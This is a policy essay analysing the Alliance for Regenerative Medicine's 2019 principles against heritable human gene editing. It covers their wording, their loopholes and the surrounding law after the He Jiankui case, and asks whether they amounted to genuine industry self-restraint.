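# The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's 2019 principles on germline editing as industry self-restraint

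## Heritable gene editing, the He Jiankui case and the law in 2019

The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine (ARM) is a trade and advocacy group for cell and gene therapy. On 27 August 2019 it released a statement of principles in which thirteen companies said they were not editing human sperm, eggs or embryos for clinical use, and would not support doing so until certain safety and ethical questions had answers. Nine months earlier a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, had announced the first gene-edited babies. When the companies signed, the United States and dozens of other countries already prohibited what He had done.

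### Somatic and germline editing

Gene editing means changing DNA at a chosen place in a living cell. The best-known tool, CRISPR-Cas9, targets a particular stretch of DNA and cuts both strands. The cell then repairs the cut, and scientists try to steer the repair, for instance by supplying a short piece of correct DNA for the cell to copy.

Somatic gene editing changes cells that play no part in reproduction. Undark's magazine report *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a boy born in 2024 with a rare and potentially fatal metabolic disorder. Doctors at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia gave him a custom-made CRISPR therapy that changed a single letter of the DNA in his liver cells. He is unlikely to pass that change on to any children, because it is in his liver.

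Germline editing changes the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos, and need not involve a pregnancy. In 2017 researchers in the United States used CRISPR on a disease gene in human embryos in the laboratory. Sargent, Sarata and Johnson (2017) explained the experiment to members of Congress in *CRISPR Gene Editing Research in Embryos Generates Scientific and Ethics Debate*. Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is called heritable human genome editing. The child may carry the change in every cell, including those that form sperm or eggs. Many countries regulate the laboratory work and the pregnancy quite differently.

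Editing embryos is attractive partly because of cost. Somatic gene therapies routinely cost millions of dollars per patient, and some patients have had dangerous immune reactions to them. One scientist, who later co-founded an embryo-editing company, put the price of editing an embryo at as little as a few thousand dollars. But most couples at risk of passing on a single-gene disease can already use in vitro fertilisation (IVF), test the embryos and implant a healthy one. Editing offers something new mainly where every embryo will inherit the disease, as when both parents have two faulty copies of the same gene. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 disorders that estimated fewer than a dozen such births a year in the United States. The numbers are larger elsewhere, with perhaps thousands of couples in sub-Saharan Africa in this position because of sickle cell disease. This is still a small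 medical market, and a large one would need wider uses, such as repairing embryos for couples who produce very few, or enhancement.

The technical case against heritable editing starts with CRISPR's errors. CRISPR can cut the wrong part of the genome, which geneticists call an off-target edit. Even when it cuts in the right place, the repair can add or delete DNA, and occasionally a whole chromosome is lost. In a 2020 study that Undark mentions, nearly nine in ten cells showed evidence of off-target edits. Two newer methods, base editing and prime editing, avoid cutting through both strands of DNA. A recent study of prime editing reduced unintended insertions and deletions to fewer than one in every 500 edits, but it used somatic cells. Dieter Egli, whose laboratory at Columbia University has tried base editing in embryos, told Undark that nobody had yet tested such tools extensively in embryos.

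Greater precision alone would not solve the problem of mosaicism. CRISPR often edits only some of an embryo's cells, or edits different cells in different ways, leaving the embryo with a mix of slightly different genomes. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing before implantation, and even if those look right, the rest may be wrong. A 2020 report by the US National Academies and Britain's Royal Society found it "difficult to envision" a method that could check every cell in time. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who studied embryo editing in Oregon before joining a biotech start-up, thinks a well-funded company could solve the problem for specific conditions within a few years. He may be right, but his industry would benefit from a solution.

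A faulty edit in an embryo can reach every tissue of the child and pass to the child's descendants, whereas one in a patient's liver, though serious for that patient, most likely affects no one else. An inherited edit may also combine with descendants' other genetic variants in ways that no trial could have covered. Once it has spread through a population, it would be hard to remove.

### The He Jiankui case

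He Jiankui edited CCR5, a gene that codes for a protein on the surface of immune cells. Most strains of HIV use this protein to enter the cells, and people born without a working copy of the gene are largely resistant to infection. According to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, a 2025 comparison of Chinese, American and British rules, the purpose was to keep an infected father from passing HIV to his children. The news broke on 26 November 2018, just before an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong. He said he had implanted two edited embryos and twin girls had been born. He also reported another pregnancy, which the Chinese government confirmed in January 2019.

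The medical reasoning was weak. Fertility clinics can already wash sperm to keep a father's HIV from reaching the child, so the girls took on the risks of editing for a benefit they hardly needed. *Clinical Germline Gene Editing* (2019), a letter dated 24 April from the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy (ASGCT) to the US health secretary, condemned the work. Its signers objected that He had acted without clear medical need, without regulatory approval and in secret, giving neither the public nor other scientists a chance to discuss the plan.

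Scientists agreed that He had gone ahead too soon but were less united on what should follow. The summit's organising committee judged the science too uncertain and the risks too great for clinical trials, but thought it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards them. Eric Lander, Feng Zhang, Emmanuelle Charpentier and other prominent scientists called in the journal *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable editing, while supporting germline research in the laboratory and somatic treatments. Four months before ARM released its statement, the signers of the ASGCT letter went further and asked governments for a binding global moratorium. They included executives of gene-editing companies, including Editas Medicine, Beam Therapeutics, Caribou Biosciences and Homology Medicines.

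In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He of illegal medical practice, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. No court had ruled on the case when the thirteen companies signed the principles in August.

### The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine

ARM was founded in 2009 and had more than 350 members when it issued the statement. Most members are companies, from start-ups to large drug makers, but research institutions, investors and patient organisations also belong. It lobbies governments on matters such as drug approval and payment for expensive one-off treatments. It has no legal power over its members' research.

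Those members sell, or hope to sell, treatments for people who are already ill. Some products are living cells, others deliver a working gene, and the gene-editing companies alter DNA in a patient's somatic cells. The ASGCT letter gives a fair picture of the diseases in view in 2019: sickle cell anaemia, beta-thalassaemia, blindness, muscular dystrophies, haemophilia and cancer. Few of these treatments had reached the market. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not approve a CRISPR-based therapy until 2023, when it approved Casgevy for sickle cell disease. A company with a somatic therapy in early trials in 2019 needed regulators, patients and investors to trust gene editing, and He had just made the same tool notorious. The letter's signers carefully distinguished somatic editing from He's germline editing. They argued that existing trial methods and regulators could handle somatic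 editing, and that it was unlikely to raise ethical problems much different from those of other therapies.

### The American spending rider

The United States restricts heritable editing through a rider, a short provision added to a bill on another subject, rather than through a standalone statute. Congress attaches the rider to the yearly act that funds the Department of Agriculture and the FDA.

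The rider blocks clinical trials through the FDA's application process. Before testing a new drug or biological product on people, a sponsor must apply to the FDA for an exemption for investigational use. The trial may ordinarily start thirty days after the agency receives the application, unless the agency objects. U.S. Congress' *H. R. 5371*, the act for fiscal year 2026, contains the rider as section 734. The rider's first sentence bars the FDA from spending money to acknowledge an application for any study that deliberately makes or alters a human embryo so that it carries "a heritable genetic modification". The second sentence deems any such application not to have been received and adds that the exemption may not take effect. Without that second sentence, a trial might have been able to start after thirty days because the agency had not replied.

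The rider closes the only lawful route to an American trial, and Undark describes it as making it illegal to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. But the rider contains no penalty of its own, and it expires with the act that contains it unless Congress renews it. It also does not cover privately funded laboratory work that never leads to a pregnancy. A separate congressional provision, in force since 1996, applies to embryo research in general, but Sargent and colleagues explain that it restricts only federal funding.

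The rider began in the House of Representatives. Reardon (2015), in *US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo Editing*, reported that a bill introduced on 17 June 2015 would stop the FDA from spending money to evaluate such products and require it to set up a committee, including religious experts, to review a coming report on embryos with three genetic parents. President Obama signed the rider into law on 18 December 2015, almost three years before the twins were born, so it was not a response to the He case. Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, in *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*, trace it to the arrival of new editing tools and their first use on human embryos.

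The rider nearly lapsed in 2019. In May, as Science's *House Spending Panel Drops U.S. Ban On Gene-Edited Babies* (2019) reported, a Democratic-led subcommittee left it out of its draft bill. On 4 June the full House Appropriations Committee restored it by voice vote. Scientific American's *Congress Revives Ban on Altering the DNA of Human Embryos* gives the arguments. Robert Aderholt, the Alabama Republican who had introduced the rider in 2015, said that the ethics "hadn't caught up with the science". Scientists who opposed it replied that dropping it would only let the FDA review these applications like any others. Some asked for a narrower change, since the wording also covers mitochondrial replacement, the "three-parent" technique, which replaces defective energy-producing structures in the egg without editing the embryo's DNA. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Florida Democrat who carries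 a cancer-risk variant of the BRCA2 gene, voted against the ban and spoke of sparing later generations of her family. Nita Lowey, who chaired the committee, supported it reluctantly. Several Democrats seem to have objected mainly to settling the question in a spending bill.

Congress has since renewed the rider. The 2026 act became law on 12 November 2025 and covered the year to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Congress did not finish the next year's bills in time, so President Trump signed a stopgap in early September (Williams, 2026, *Trump signs bill funding the government through December*), which runs to 11 December. Stopgaps usually carry existing riders forward. The previous year's stopgap, U.S. Congress' *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2026*, continued funding "under the authority and conditions" of the earlier acts. If the current one does the same, the ban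 remains in force in early December 2026, and a further stopgap would extend it. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, considered a further stopgap the most likely outcome.

There is little sign that Congress or the administration wants to remove the ban. The U.S. House of Representatives passed a 2027 bill in June with section 734 intact. The President's budget request also keeps the rider, although notes from the U.S. Department of Agriculture show that the administration asked to delete many of the provisions around it. The rider remains surprisingly little known for such an important rule. In *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, a review of the House bill by food and drug lawyers, Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues (2026) suggested that section 734 might be a step towards tighter constraints, although the ban was by then more than ten years old.

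### Other countries

*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020), the widest count of national rules, covers 106 countries and reports relevant policy documents in 96. Two of its four authors work at the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group that opposes heritable editing, but the team published its source documents and its classification of each country, so others can check the work. The figures that follow are for those 96 countries and come from the group's own summary, *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*.

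| Position in 2020 | Heritable editing (to start a pregnancy) | Germline editing in the laboratory only |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited outright | 70 | 19 |
| Prohibited, with possible exceptions | 5 | 4 |
| Permitted | 0 | 11 |
| Unclear | 3 | 6 |
| No policy on the point | 18 | 56 |

Seventy-five countries prohibited heritable editing and none permitted it. Some of these prohibitions rest on the Council of Europe's 1997 Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine (the Oviedo Convention), a binding treaty that 29 European countries had joined. Article 13, quoted in *Human Germline Interventions* (Hildt, 2016), allows changes to the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and only if they do not aim to alter the genome of descendants.

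In this survey, "prohibited" can refer to a ban in guidelines or codes as well as in legislation or treaties, and a guideline may carry no penalty. The survey classifies the texts as written. Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021) told a critic in *Response to Levrier re* that they had not speculated about how courts or legislatures might later revise or apply those texts.

The difference mattered in China, where health ministry rules from 2003 already barred fertility clinics from altering the genes of embryos meant for pregnancy. The rules did not make this a crime, so prosecutors had to charge He with practising medicine illegally. In May 2019 several leading Chinese ethicists called in *Nature* for an overhaul that included stronger regulation, registration and monitoring. China then amended its criminal law, effective March 2021, to make implanting a gene-edited embryo an offence in itself,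 punishable by up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases.

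## What the 2019 statement says and what it commits its signatories to

ARM released the statement in Geneva, where an expert committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) was discussing how to prevent pregnancies from edited embryos. A month earlier the WHO had accepted the committee's view that clinical germline editing was "irresponsible at this time", according to Inside Precision Medicine's *Alliance for Regenerative Medicine Joins Consensus Against Germline Gene Editing*. Discover's *NIH Director on Human Gene Editing* recounts that in June the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans to implant embryos edited at CCR5, the same gene He Jiankui had chosen. Rebrikov later switched to a gene linked to inherited hearing loss.

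ARM's Gene Editing Task Force, a group of companies developing gene-editing treatments, wrote the statement. Cell & Gene's *Alliance For Regenerative Medicine (ARM) Releases Therapeutic Developers' Statement Of Principles* (2019) gives the full text and lists the thirteen original signatories: Sangamo Therapeutics, CRISPR Therapeutics, Intellia Therapeutics, Editas Medicine, Caribou Biosciences, bluebird bio, Precision Biosciences, Homology Medicines, Casebia Therapeutics, BlueRock Therapeutics, Audentes Therapeutics, Tmunity Therapeutics and LogicBio Therapeutics. Several were already well advanced in developing somatic treatments. *Establishing Standards for Gene Editing* (Hong, 2019) mentions CRISPR Therapeutics' trial of edited blood stem cells for sickle cell disease and beta-thalassaemia, and a bluebird bio gene therapy that European regulators had approved earlier that year.

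Two more companies signed later. The web version, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *ARM Gene Editing Task Force Therapeutic Developers' Statement of Principles* (2019), gives a total of 15 signatories but does not name them in its text, so it is unclear which two joined. Beam Therapeutics and Cellectis, whose executives had signed the April letter to the US health secretary, were not among the original 13.

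### The five principles

In the first and longest principle, the companies endorse therapeutic editing of somatic cells under the oversight of national or regional regulators. They argue that most genetic diseases can be treated this way, though in 2019 this was more a prediction than a description of existing treatments. ARM's chief executive, Janet Lambert, told BioCentury that the companies wanted to convey how much the ethical issues of germline editing differ from those of somatic editing (*Gene editing companies say human germline editing 'currently inappropriate'*).

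In this principle, the companies say they "do not support" editing sperm, eggs or fertilised embryos "for the purposes of human implantation". They also do not support "implantation of a human embryo carrying gene modified cells", a wider category. They count pluripotent stem cells, which can copy themselves and develop into any type of cell in the body, as somatic cells "for the purposes of this document".

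In the second principle, the companies support work by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US Pharmacopeia and the International Organization for Standardization on technical standards for measuring gene-editing errors. They mention mosaicism and off-target effects on genes that suppress or promote cancer. Both problems are also part of the safety case against heritable editing, but the companies do not make meeting any standard a condition for allowing it.

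The third principle concerns the regulation of somatic editing. The companies describe the existing frameworks of the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) as sound. They want such frameworks to keep evolving and to remain "the primary regulatory and enforcement mechanism". They also warn that "arbitrary and ancillary oversight bodies or processes" could delay research and so harm patients, but they give no example of such a body.

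In the fourth principle, the companies call germline editing "currently inappropriate" in human clinical settings. They say they "are not modifying human germline cells for use in human clinical studies". They argue that the technology is not mature enough for trials and that many "safety, ethical, legal, and societal issues" remain unresolved.

In the fifth principle, "Common Commitment", the companies describe themselves as "solely focused on somatic cell approaches" to treatment. They do not "support or condone" germline editing in clinical trials or for implantation "unless and until" the ethical and potential safety questions "are adequately addressed". They add that they would support an effort to discuss these issues internationally.

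The press release from the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine (2019) omits the sentence on stem cells, the one on embryos "carrying gene modified cells" and the line in which the signatories say they are committed. Some of the coverage also made the statement sound stronger than it was by reporting promises the signatories had not made. *Declaration on genome editing released by biotech companies*, in BioNews, described the thirteen companies as "pledging not to use genome-editing in germline cells", which would rule out laboratory work too. Hong similarly wrote of a pledge to prevent germline editing research, at least for now.

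### What kind of promise it is

Most of the sentences about the germline are not promises, and the phrase "we will not" does not appear in the five principles. "Are not modifying" and "are solely focused" describe what the companies were doing in August 2019, so a company that started a germline programme two years later would not have made either statement false.

In other sentences, the signatories withhold support. "We do not support or condone" applies to what other people do as well as to the companies' own work, but it is vague about what a signatory has to do or avoid. Paying for a clinical trial would plainly be support. It is much less clear that a company would be condoning a trial if it heard about one and kept quiet, and the signatories took on no duty to report anybody.

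The refusal in the fifth principle is also conditional. Such a condition can constrain a company that wants to proceed only if someone can tell when it has been met. The statement sets no test for this, such as a maximum rate of off-target edits or a required amount of animal evidence, and it names no one to decide. Inside Precision Medicine took the companies to mean that the FDA and the EMA should settle the outstanding questions, but the passage about those agencies is in the third principle, which deals with somatic editing, and nothing in the text connects it to the condition. The statement also sets no date for lifting or reviewing the restriction.

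The condition in the fifth principle is also narrower than the list of problems in the fourth. The fourth lists safety, ethical, legal and societal issues, but the fifth requires only that the ethical and safety questions be addressed. The drafters may not have intended the difference, but a signatory that wanted to go ahead could point out that the condition never included public agreement.

James Burns, then chief executive of Casebia, told BioPharma Dive that the companies still had to discuss what the ethical, scientific and safety standard should be. "I think we'll know when we get there," he said, adding that it was hard to define in advance. That is reasonable for a young technology, but it means that thirteen companies had agreed to a condition without agreeing on what would satisfy it.

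Only the line above the signatures makes the statement something like an undertaking: "We the undersigned are committed to this Statement of Principles". On a strict reading, the companies committed themselves only to a set of opinions and a description of their current work. On a fairer reading, each signatory promised to stay out of clinical germline editing, and not to help others with it, for as long as it believed the questions were open. A company that had committed itself to the sentence "we are not modifying human germline cells" could not, on this reading, start doing so a month later if nothing else had changed.

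The 2019 statement sets no penalty for breaking that promise. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Code of Conduct* (2025) allows a company's membership to be revoked after a two-thirds board vote, on clear evidence of a violation. The code does not mention germline editing, but it requires all members to follow the rules of the relevant regulators. A member that implanted edited embryos against those rules would therefore risk expulsion, but one that did so with a regulator's permission would be breaking only the 2019 statement and would face no formal penalty.

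### Five hard cases

A signatory could edit human embryos in the laboratory and destroy them after a few days without breaching the statement, since every refusal in it concerns clinical studies, clinical trials or implantation. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* separates such research from reproductive use by definition, keeping the term "germline genome editing" for work that does not lead to reproduction. The companies used one term for both and relied on qualifying phrases to distinguish them. But a company with an embryo-editing product in development could no longer truthfully call itself "solely focused" on somatic approaches, even if it were years away from a trial.

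A company might instead license its editing tool to a fertility clinic abroad. The signatory would not be modifying any germline cells itself, so the report of its own conduct would remain true. But if it knew that the clinic planned pregnancies, it would be supporting them in any ordinary sense of the word. A general licence to a clinic that has not announced its plans is harder to judge. The signatories did not promise to restrict what licensees could do or to check up on them, although patent holders can do both. According to *Governance Choices of Genome Editing Patents*, the Broad Institute, a Massachusetts research centre and major patent holder, forbids the licensees of its CRISPR patents to engage in human germline engineering. A licensee that ignored such a term would breach its contract and could lose a technology it needed. ARM's code of conduct also condemns using countries with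 weak regulation to get around patient-safety standards, but this would not cover a clinic in a country with a proper regulator that allowed the procedure.

A signatory could announce that the safety and ethical questions now have adequate answers. The other signatories could disagree in public, but they could not show that the company had broken its word, because nobody has the authority to decide whether the condition has been met. There is also no procedure for withdrawing, so the company would not have to notify the others. In the United States, the spending rider would still be an obstacle.

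In August 2019, shortly before ARM published the statement, the German drug company Bayer agreed to buy BlueRock, one of the thirteen signatories, for up to $600 million, as Inside Precision Medicine noted. Bayer itself did not sign. The statement does not mention parent companies, subsidiaries or successors, unlike ARM's code, which refers to products of members "or their affiliates". If a buyer keeps a signatory as a separate company, the signature presumably still stands, but the buyer can pursue germline editing through another part of its business. If the buyer absorbs the signatory completely, the company that signed may no longer exist.

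In the last case, a laboratory could in principle edit a pluripotent stem cell, check the result, grow the cell into an egg or sperm and use that to create an embryo. This would avoid the mosaicism that makes direct embryo editing so hard to check, because the edit would be in every cell of the embryo from fertilisation. Since the companies class pluripotent stem cells as somatic, the editing step would seem to fall under the kind of work they endorse. A signatory could then argue that it had never edited a sperm, an egg or an embryo.

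That argument fails for any pregnancy, because the sentence about embryos "carrying gene modified cells" applies equally to an embryo edited directly and to one made from an edited stem cell. The sentence does not stop a company from growing the eggs or creating the embryos in the laboratory. It also has no "unless and until" condition. Read literally, it commits the signatories to refusing to support implantation even after every safety and ethical question has been answered, which they probably did not intend.

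### Four earlier texts

The people behind the statement had once asked for much more. In March 2015, amid rumours that scientists had already edited human embryos, Edward Lanphier, Fyodor Urnov and three colleagues published a comment in *Nature*. Lanphier was chairman of ARM and chief executive of Sangamo, where Urnov also worked. Scientific American's *DNA Editing of Human Embryos Alarms Scientists* reports that they called on scientists to agree not to modify human embryos even for research. They argued that others could exploit such research for non-therapeutic changes and that a public outcry could hold back the development of treatments. BioCentury's *Sangamo CEO wants moratorium on germline gene editing* (2015) reports that the proposed moratorium was meant to give interested parties time to discuss the ethics. *Human Germline CRISPR-Cas Modification* also lists off-target changes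 and the availability of embryo screening among the concerns that this group and another group of scientists raised that year.

Many researchers thought a halt to laboratory work went too far, because germline editing might one day eliminate inherited diseases. Xingxu Huang, a geneticist in Shanghai, was then seeking permission to edit discarded embryos that would never develop to term.

On 2 June 2015 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine (2015) took the stricter side, announcing that it was "neither appropriate nor acceptable" to pursue germline modification research at that time. It called for a voluntary moratorium while the wider scientific community examined safety and ethics. The 2019 signatories dropped the objection to research without mentioning the earlier position or explaining the change. They also left out the word "moratorium". Part of the reason may be that embryo research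 had become more ordinary by then, with American scientists publishing an experiment in 2017.

By March 2019, after the He case, the argument was mainly about pregnancies. That month in *Nature*, eighteen researchers from seven countries called for a moratorium. One of them, Emmanuelle Charpentier, had co-founded CRISPR Therapeutics, which signed the Alliance's statement in August. Under the proposal, as described in Science News' *Geneticists push for a 5-year global ban on gene-edited babies* (2019), each country would voluntarily pledge not to allow clinical trials for about five years and would then decide for itself.

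Alta Charo, a bioethicist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, saw only "a dictionary" between the call for a moratorium and earlier declarations that heritable editing would be irresponsible. Paul Berg, one of the eighteen, conceded that the difference was mostly semantic but thought scientists should say outright that nobody should do it. A British campaign, Stop Designer Babies, objected to any temporary halt. It saw the moratorium as preparing the public for eventual permission and wanted a permanent legal ban, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *One Week Later*. The same objection applies to "unless and until" in the August statement, since both formulas treat heritable editing as something that might become acceptable. That is sensible to anyone who thinks the main problem is safety, but it concedes the main point for anyone who thinks it wrong to choose a descendant's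 genes at all.

The April letter to the US health secretary contained the strongest demand of the four, a "binding global moratorium". Its signers also wanted an accessible way to report possible violations. They wanted the moratorium to last at least until a broad range of groups, including patients and faith communities, reached a "societal consensus", a stricter condition than the companies set in August.

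| Text | Who spoke | Embryo research in the laboratory | Force | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature* comment, March 2015 | Five authors, including ARM's chairman | Opposed | Voluntary agreement among scientists | After discussion; no date |
| ARM position, June 2015 | ARM as an organisation | Opposed | Voluntary moratorium | After discussion; no date |
| *Nature* call, March 2019 | Eighteen researchers | Allowed | Voluntary pledges by countries | After about five years, country by country |
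| Letter to the health secretary, April 2019 | More than 60 individuals | Outside the moratorium | Binding on all countries | On societal consensus |
| The 2019 statement, August | Thirteen companies | Outside the refusals | Companies' own word | When ethical and safety questions are "adequately addressed" |

The August statement is the weakest of the five in several respects. Its signatories did not ask governments to prohibit anything, and they set no time period, although in 2025 ARM joined a call for a ten-year moratorium. The statement is stronger in one respect, because thirteen companies signed a description of their own work, and outsiders could hold each company to it. The earlier texts came from individuals or a trade group and were mostly addressed to other scientists or to governments.

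Five of those companies, Caribou, Casebia, Editas, Homology and Tmunity, had executives among the signers of the April letter. Inside Precision Medicine described the August statement as echoing the letter. Both objected to clinical use, but the letter called for a binding moratorium, while the companies offered in August to support "an effort to discuss" the issues internationally. Burns had signed the letter as Casebia's chief executive. Tim Hunt, Editas's head of corporate affairs, had also signed it, and his comment on ARM's website welcomes the August statement as "an important document".

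## Whether the statement was restraint, and what happened afterwards

A company restrains itself when it voluntarily forgoes something it could do and would gain by doing. A sceptic can argue that the 2019 statement does not meet this definition, because the signatories made somatic treatments and so gave up little, the law in their main markets already barred heritable editing, nobody could enforce the promise, and the people likely to edit embryos had not signed it. These points are largely true, though some matter less than they seem to.

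### What the signatories gave up

The companies said they had no germline programme to stop, so signing cost them no revenue. The medical market for germline editing was also small. Max Berry, co-founder of a company called Nucleostream, told a conference in Berkeley in June 2025 that curing disease was a poor reason to edit embryos, because screening lets nearly all couples avoid serious genetic disease. Undark reports that one of his slides read "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement". If Berry is right, the only large market was for taller or cleverer children, and a company seeking FDA approval for a sickle cell treatment had strong reason to avoid it. That market may never exist, because traits such as intelligence depend on many genes and experts doubt that editing could change them much.

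By signing, the companies gave up some of their freedom to edit embryos later, but not much, because the statement was loosely worded. They had editing tools and people who knew how to use them, and they might have turned both to embryos if the science improved. Such a programme can attract investors, as Preventive, an American start-up, showed when it launched in 2025 with about $30 million.

### What the law already forbade

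American law already prevented signatories from running a trial of edited embryos in the United States, and obeying the law is not self-restraint. But the promise went further than the law in two ways. It had no expiry date, whereas the American spending rider must be renewed every year and had nearly lapsed that June. It also covered work abroad, where the rider has no force and where some people in the field have since considered working. Berry suggested implanting edited embryos in another country and thought that a well-funded group could "probably get this done" in 12 to 24 months. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive was considering work outside the United States, possibly in the United Arab Emirates.

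A signatory that implanted edited embryos in a lightly regulated country would violate the statement even if it broke no local law. Probably none of the thirteen was tempted. They depended on the FDA and the EMA to approve their treatments, and starting such a pregnancy would likely have made both agencies trust them less.

It is hard to show that the statement made legislation easier to pass, a benefit that defenders of voluntary promises often claim for them. The rider and the House committee's 2019 vote to keep it both predate the statement. A politician defending the ban could later point out that leading gene-editing companies did not want the business, which may have helped a little, but it is hard to name a renewal that depended on that argument.

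### Enforcement and the Broad Institute's licences

A signatory that broke the promise could lose its reputation, which is a real penalty for a company that needs hospitals and investors to trust it. Journalists could quote the statement it had signed. The penalty would be weaker if the company claimed that the "unless and until" condition had been met.

The Broad Institute has more control over the companies that use its tools, because they could lose the technology if they breach their patent licences. Karen Zusi-Tran, a spokeswoman for the institute, told Undark that its written licences for CRISPR technologies "prohibit any use for human germline modification". On its face, this covers laboratory embryos as well as pregnancies, and the quoted term has no "unless and until" condition. The Broad also licenses base editing and prime editing, the two methods that look most promising for embryos.

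Non-profit institutions and government agencies do not need a written licence to use the technologies for internal research, so the licences' prohibition does not reach most university laboratories. In June 2026 a team led from Cambridge, with collaborators at the Broad, published a base-editing study of the NANOG gene in human embryos, according to the University of Cambridge (2026). The study was basic research with no pregnancy intended, but it shows how much embryo editing can go on even though the licences forbid it to companies. A patent is also valid only in the countries that granted it, so a clinic elsewhere might not need a licence. Even where the patent applies, the Broad has to learn of a violation and choose to act on it, and it could also change its licence terms.

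Even so, the licences can deny a company permission to use patented tools, which the statement cannot do. A co-inventor of prime editing has joined Preventive's team, but that does not give the company permission to use the patent. To sell embryo editing in the United States with the Broad's tools, Preventive would presumably have to persuade the institute to drop its prohibition.

### The people who had not signed

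He Jiankui and Denis Rebrikov were both university scientists, and Rebrikov announced his plans two months before the companies signed. The start-ups that now want to edit embryos came later. The thirteen companies that signed had no interest in germline work, and their promise did not bind either scientist or any of the start-ups.

The statement could still have made life harder for them by helping to mark heritable editing as something respectable companies do not do. There is some evidence of such a norm. In a 2026 column reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, a biotechnology journalist reported hearing from scientists who privately want a more liberal approach to embryo editing but are mostly too timid to say so. But the journalist thought these scientists also had He Jiankui's imprisonment in mind, and summits, national academies and governments had all condemned heritable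 editing before the companies did. Nobody can say how much of the timidity is due to the statement's thirteen signatures, but my guess is very little.

The norm has not kept outsiders isolated either. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist at Oregon Health & Science University, began advising Preventive in October 2025, although she told Undark that some people in these companies were naive about what could go wrong.

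### Self-interest and the WHO registry

The companies had an interest in keeping their distance from He. ARM's chairman and his co-authors had openly worried in 2015 that a public outcry over embryos would hold back somatic treatments, and Hong read the 2019 statement as an intentional effort to set the industry apart from "rogue scientists abroad". This does not make the promise insincere. A company is more likely to keep a promise that suits it, and patients waiting for somatic treatments shared that interest. But if a company expects to lose more from germline work than it would gain, staying out is prudence rather than self-restraint, and it may change its mind when that expectation changes.

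The third principle, which warns against "arbitrary and ancillary oversight bodies or processes", may reflect a less obvious interest. In March 2019 the WHO's expert committee proposed a central registry of all human genome editing research, including somatic work. Margaret Hamburg, the committee's co-chair, hoped funders and journals would help enforce it by requiring registration before funding or publishing a study, according to Axios' *World Health Organization calls for strong gene editing framework* (2019). Within days the trade press reported concern that global standards might inadvertently hurt developers of somatic treatments, as in Pink Sheet's *WHO's Human Genome Editing Standards Must Not Impact Somatic Cell Research* (2019).

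ASGCT, the professional society behind the April letter, openly objected to registering somatic research. In a letter to the committee dated 16 August, *Clinical Application of Gene Editing* (2019), it argued that registration could duplicate national requirements and that the paperwork could delay treatments. It asked the committee to consider requiring registration only for work on germline cells and embryos. Eleven days later, ARM released the companies' statement in Geneva, on the second day of the committee's next meeting.

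The companies did not name the WHO or the registry in their warning, so the connection is an inference, but a reasonable one given the timing, the place and the similar complaint from ASGCT. ARM's later reaction also fits, since it shows that ARM had evidently been worried about the registry. *WHO Launches Registry for Gene Editing Studies* (Mezher, 2019) reported that the WHO announced on 29 August that the registry's first phase would cover both somatic and germline trials. Pink Sheet's *WHO OKs New Genome Editing Registry, Calls For Governance Framework* reported that ARM welcomed the news that the registry would burden developers less than ARM had originally thought.

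The industry had a fair point. As Hong noted, a registry that relies on journals and funders cannot reach a scientist who has private money and no wish to publish, a description that fits a future He better than Sangamo or Editas. But a registry limited to heritable editing would depend on people volunteering to record something that most countries prohibit. ASGCT itself later saw some value in the plan, suggesting in comments on the WHO's *Draft Governance Framework* that the registry might help create "a culture of deterrence" against starting controversial work without reporting it.

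If the inference is right, the companies offered to stay out of a field they had no plans to enter while resisting oversight of their own. The statement would then be partly a lobbying document, as one would expect from a trade group, but the refusal to edit embryos would be no less genuine.

### The signatories since 2019

No signatory is publicly known to have edited embryos for clinical use or to have announced plans to do so. NPR (2025) described Manhattan Project, a start-up that revealed its plans in August 2025, as the first company to say publicly that it would try to create gene-edited babies. Aleksei Mikhalchenko, the former Oregon embryo researcher, told Undark that in six years in the field he had seen no sign of a push towards the clinic until 2025. Early laboratory work or a licensing deal might never have become public, though the laboratory work would not have breached the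 principles.

Many of the signatories have changed hands:

| Signatory | What happened |
|---|---|
| BlueRock | Bayer bought it in 2019 |
| Casebia | CRISPR Therapeutics, another signatory, took over its management in 2019 |
| Audentes | Astellas bought it in 2020 |
| LogicBio | AstraZeneca's rare-disease unit, Alexion, bought it in 2022 |
| Tmunity | Gilead's subsidiary Kite bought it in 2023 |
| Homology | Merged with Q32 Bio in 2024 |
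| bluebird bio | The investment firms Carlyle and SK Capital bought it in 2025 |

That is seven of the original thirteen. Among the new owners and partners, only CRISPR Therapeutics was an original signatory. The doubt about whether BlueRock's promise survived its sale to Bayer therefore applies to about half the signatories.

Seven years without a known breach do not show that the statement prevented one. Evidence of that would be a signatory that wanted to enter the field but held back because of what it had signed, for example by abandoning a project or refusing to grant a licence. No such case is public. Beam and Cellectis were not among the original thirteen signatories, and neither is known to have started a clinical germline programme, though one or both may be among the later signatories. If NPR was right about Manhattan Project, no company, signatory or not, had announced such plans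 in the six years after the statement.

The norm may have restrained everybody, as a defender could argue, but the law, the poor state of the science and He Jiankui's prison sentence would have had much the same effect without the companies' help.

### The embryo-editing start-ups

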